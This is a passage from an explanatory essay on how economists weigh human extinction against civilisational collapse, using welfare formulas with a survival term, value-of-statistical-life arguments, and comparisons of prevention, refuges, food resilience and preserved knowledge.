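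Cremer and Kemp object that a long future without industry need not seem so bad to someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality. Even someone who only counts lives has a reason not to treat extinction and unrecoverable collapse as equally bad. If a population of 100 million farmers lasted for a million years after a collapse, with an average life of 50 years, 2 trillion more people would live, about 20 times the number who have ever lived. Extinction would prevent all those lives. That number looks negligible only when compared with a much larger future population, such as one that settles other planets.

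### A survival term that falls to zero

Economists can express the special loss from extinction by adding one term to a standard measure of welfare. Leigh writes it as

*W* = E[∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) *u*(*c*ₜ) *S*ₜ d*t*]

Here *c*ₜ is consumption at time *t*, and *u* converts it into wellbeing. The integral adds up wellbeing from now onwards, discounting later years at rate *ρ*. E takes the average over possible futures, and *e* is again the mathematical constant. Extinction permanently changes the survival term *S*ₜ from one to zero, so the integral counts no wellbeing after it.

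An ordinary disaster lowers *c*ₜ for a while and leaves *S*ₜ at one. If wellbeing would otherwise stay constant and *ρ* is 1 percent a year, the whole future is worth 100 years of present wellbeing. A disaster that halved wellbeing for ten years would reduce that value by about 4.8 years, so extinction would be 21 times as bad. If *ρ* were 5 percent, the future would be worth 20 years, and extinction would be about five times as bad as the same disaster.

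Leigh thinks discount rates of 3 to 5 percent make sense for income but not for human lives. At 5 percent a year, one life today would be worth more than 8 billion lives 500 years from now.

The formula can't represent a war that kills 99 percent of people unless the economist also multiplies *u*(*c*ₜ) by the number of people alive. Otherwise, welfare would not change if the survivors were as rich as before. Unrecoverable collapse is also awkward to represent. Leigh would set *S*ₜ to zero for a catastrophe that rules out recovery, but an economist could instead leave it at one and lower wellbeing for ever. If the survivors' wellbeing were a tenth of today's, the welfare loss from collapse would be 90 percent of the loss from extinction in this example, so treating the two as equal would be a small mistake, but it would be a large one if their wellbeing were half of today's.

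Benefits to people alive today are enough to justify a lot of spending on prevention. Jones uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people pay to avoid small risks. If people would pay $10,000 to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, the value is $10 million. At that value, someone facing a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe over the next 20 years would pay up to $100,000 to remove it, or $5,000 a year. According to Leigh, some versions of Jones's model justify spending 1 percent of national output each year on reducing the risk, with no weight on future generations. In the main version in which people care only about themselves, the figure is above 8 percent.

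The right amount to spend depends on how much of the risk the money can remove, which nobody knows well. If $5,000 a year removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be a poor bargain on these terms.

Jones's result is a strong reason to prevent mass death, but not a special reason to prevent extinction. A 1 percent chance of a disaster that killed 99 percent of people would justify almost as much spending on prevention as a 1 percent chance of extinction. In the example with hazards A and B, an average person has a 1.2 percent chance of dying from A and a 0.2 percent chance of dying from B. People who cared only about their own lives would pay about six times as much to remove A, although B is the greater extinction risk. On this argument, they would also pay nothing to avoid a disempowerment that left them alive and comfortable.

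### Which measures help

Prevention reduces the risk of both collapse and extinction, while measures that take effect after a disaster often help mainly with one of them.

| Measure | Effect on collapse | Effect on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing the hazard, for example by avoiding nuclear war or banning work on mirror bacteria | Makes it less likely | Makes it less likely |
| Food resilience, such as plans for new foods and continued trade | Could save billions of lives and keep institutions working | Usually small, since some people would have food anyway |
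| Protection for essential workers in a pandemic | Keeps food, water and power available | Small, unless the pandemic would also reach isolated groups |
| Refuges | Little direct effect | Large if they survive what kills everyone else |
| Preserved knowledge, seeds and tools | Makes recovery faster and more likely | Indirect, because survivors spend less time in a weak position |

Halving the chance of hazard A would prevent about 50 million expected deaths and cut the chance of extinction by 0.005 percentage points. Suppose instead that a refuge would survive half of the catastrophes, from either hazard, that would otherwise cause extinction. It would cut the chance of extinction by 0.055 points, 11 times as much, but of the people now alive, it would save only the few inside. A government that used Jones's argument to set its budget would never build the refuge. Someone who agreed with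 Parfit might build it first, if the people inside could eventually repopulate the world.

By contrast, if food resilience halved the number of deaths when A struck without causing extinction, it would prevent another 50 million expected deaths but might not change the chance of extinction at all. It could reduce that chance by preventing hunger from leading to a second war, or by helping a society keep its laboratories running so that it could stop a later disease.

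Preserved knowledge could reduce extinction risk by shortening the time that survivors remain exposed to natural hazards, though it would not help people who could not survive the first winter. If books, seeds and tools cut recovery from 20,000 years to 2,000, the chance of dying out first would fall from 21 percent to about 2 percent, assuming the upper limit on natural risk for *Homo sapiens*.

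Measures that take effect after a disaster are of little use against permanent disempowerment, which may involve no disaster at all. A refuge stocked with seeds would not restore anyone's influence over AI systems that ran the world. Sienicki and Sienicki also warn that the same institutions and infrastructure may be needed both to prevent a catastrophe and to recover from it, so a country could lose several safeguards at once, even if it had counted them as separate.

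### When combining the outcomes does no harm

Separate forecasts are not always necessary. Clancy asks whether faster scientific progress is good on balance, given that it makes people richer and healthier but may also let many people engineer deadly viruses sooner. The model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year, which delays both the benefits and the danger.

If pandemics kill people but do not end civilisation, the benefits of science fairly clearly outweigh the harm. In Clancy's main model, this holds unless the new dangers add more than about 0.15 percentage points to everyone's yearly chance of dying. The experts' forecasts in the tournament imply an increase of about 0.04 points, and the superforecasters' forecasts imply about 0.002.

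The answer changes when Clancy adds a yearly chance, *d*ₓ, of an event that cuts off the long-run future. This includes a pandemic that kills everyone and one that kills enough people for society to collapse completely. Leaving out a factor close to one, a year of faster science then has an extra cost of

*d*ₓ × *V*

where *V* is now the value of the long-run future, measured in years of the whole world's present wellbeing. The experts' forecasts put *d*ₓ at 1 in 4,375. With that figure, the main model favours a pause if the future is worth more than 472 such years, and a version with more realistic assumptions about health favours one above 95 years. The superforecasters put *d*ₓ at 1 in 625,000, which raises the thresholds to about 91,000 and 19,000 years. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

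Combining extinction and complete collapse is acceptable here if both would destroy almost the same amount of value and the decision would change their probabilities together. A one-year pause plausibly meets the second condition, since it would delay the technology that could cause either outcome. If the losses are also almost equal, someone deciding only whether to pause would need the combined probability but not how it divides between the two outcomes.

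The first condition fails if societies can recover. Suppose that 90 percent of the events in *d*ₓ were collapses with survivors, and that half of those societies later regained the whole long-run future. The average loss per event would be 55 percent of *V*, and the threshold would rise from 472 years to about 860. Clancy defines *d*ₓ to include complete collapse but takes its values from forecasts of extinction, so those values may be too low if collapse with survivors is more likely than extinction.

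The second condition fails when the choice is between measures that work after a disaster. A refuge could turn some extinctions into collapses with a few survivors, which would not change the combined probability of extinction or collapse. A funder could use that probability to decide whether to slow research on viruses, but would need separate estimates of extinction and collapse to choose between a refuge and a store of seeds.
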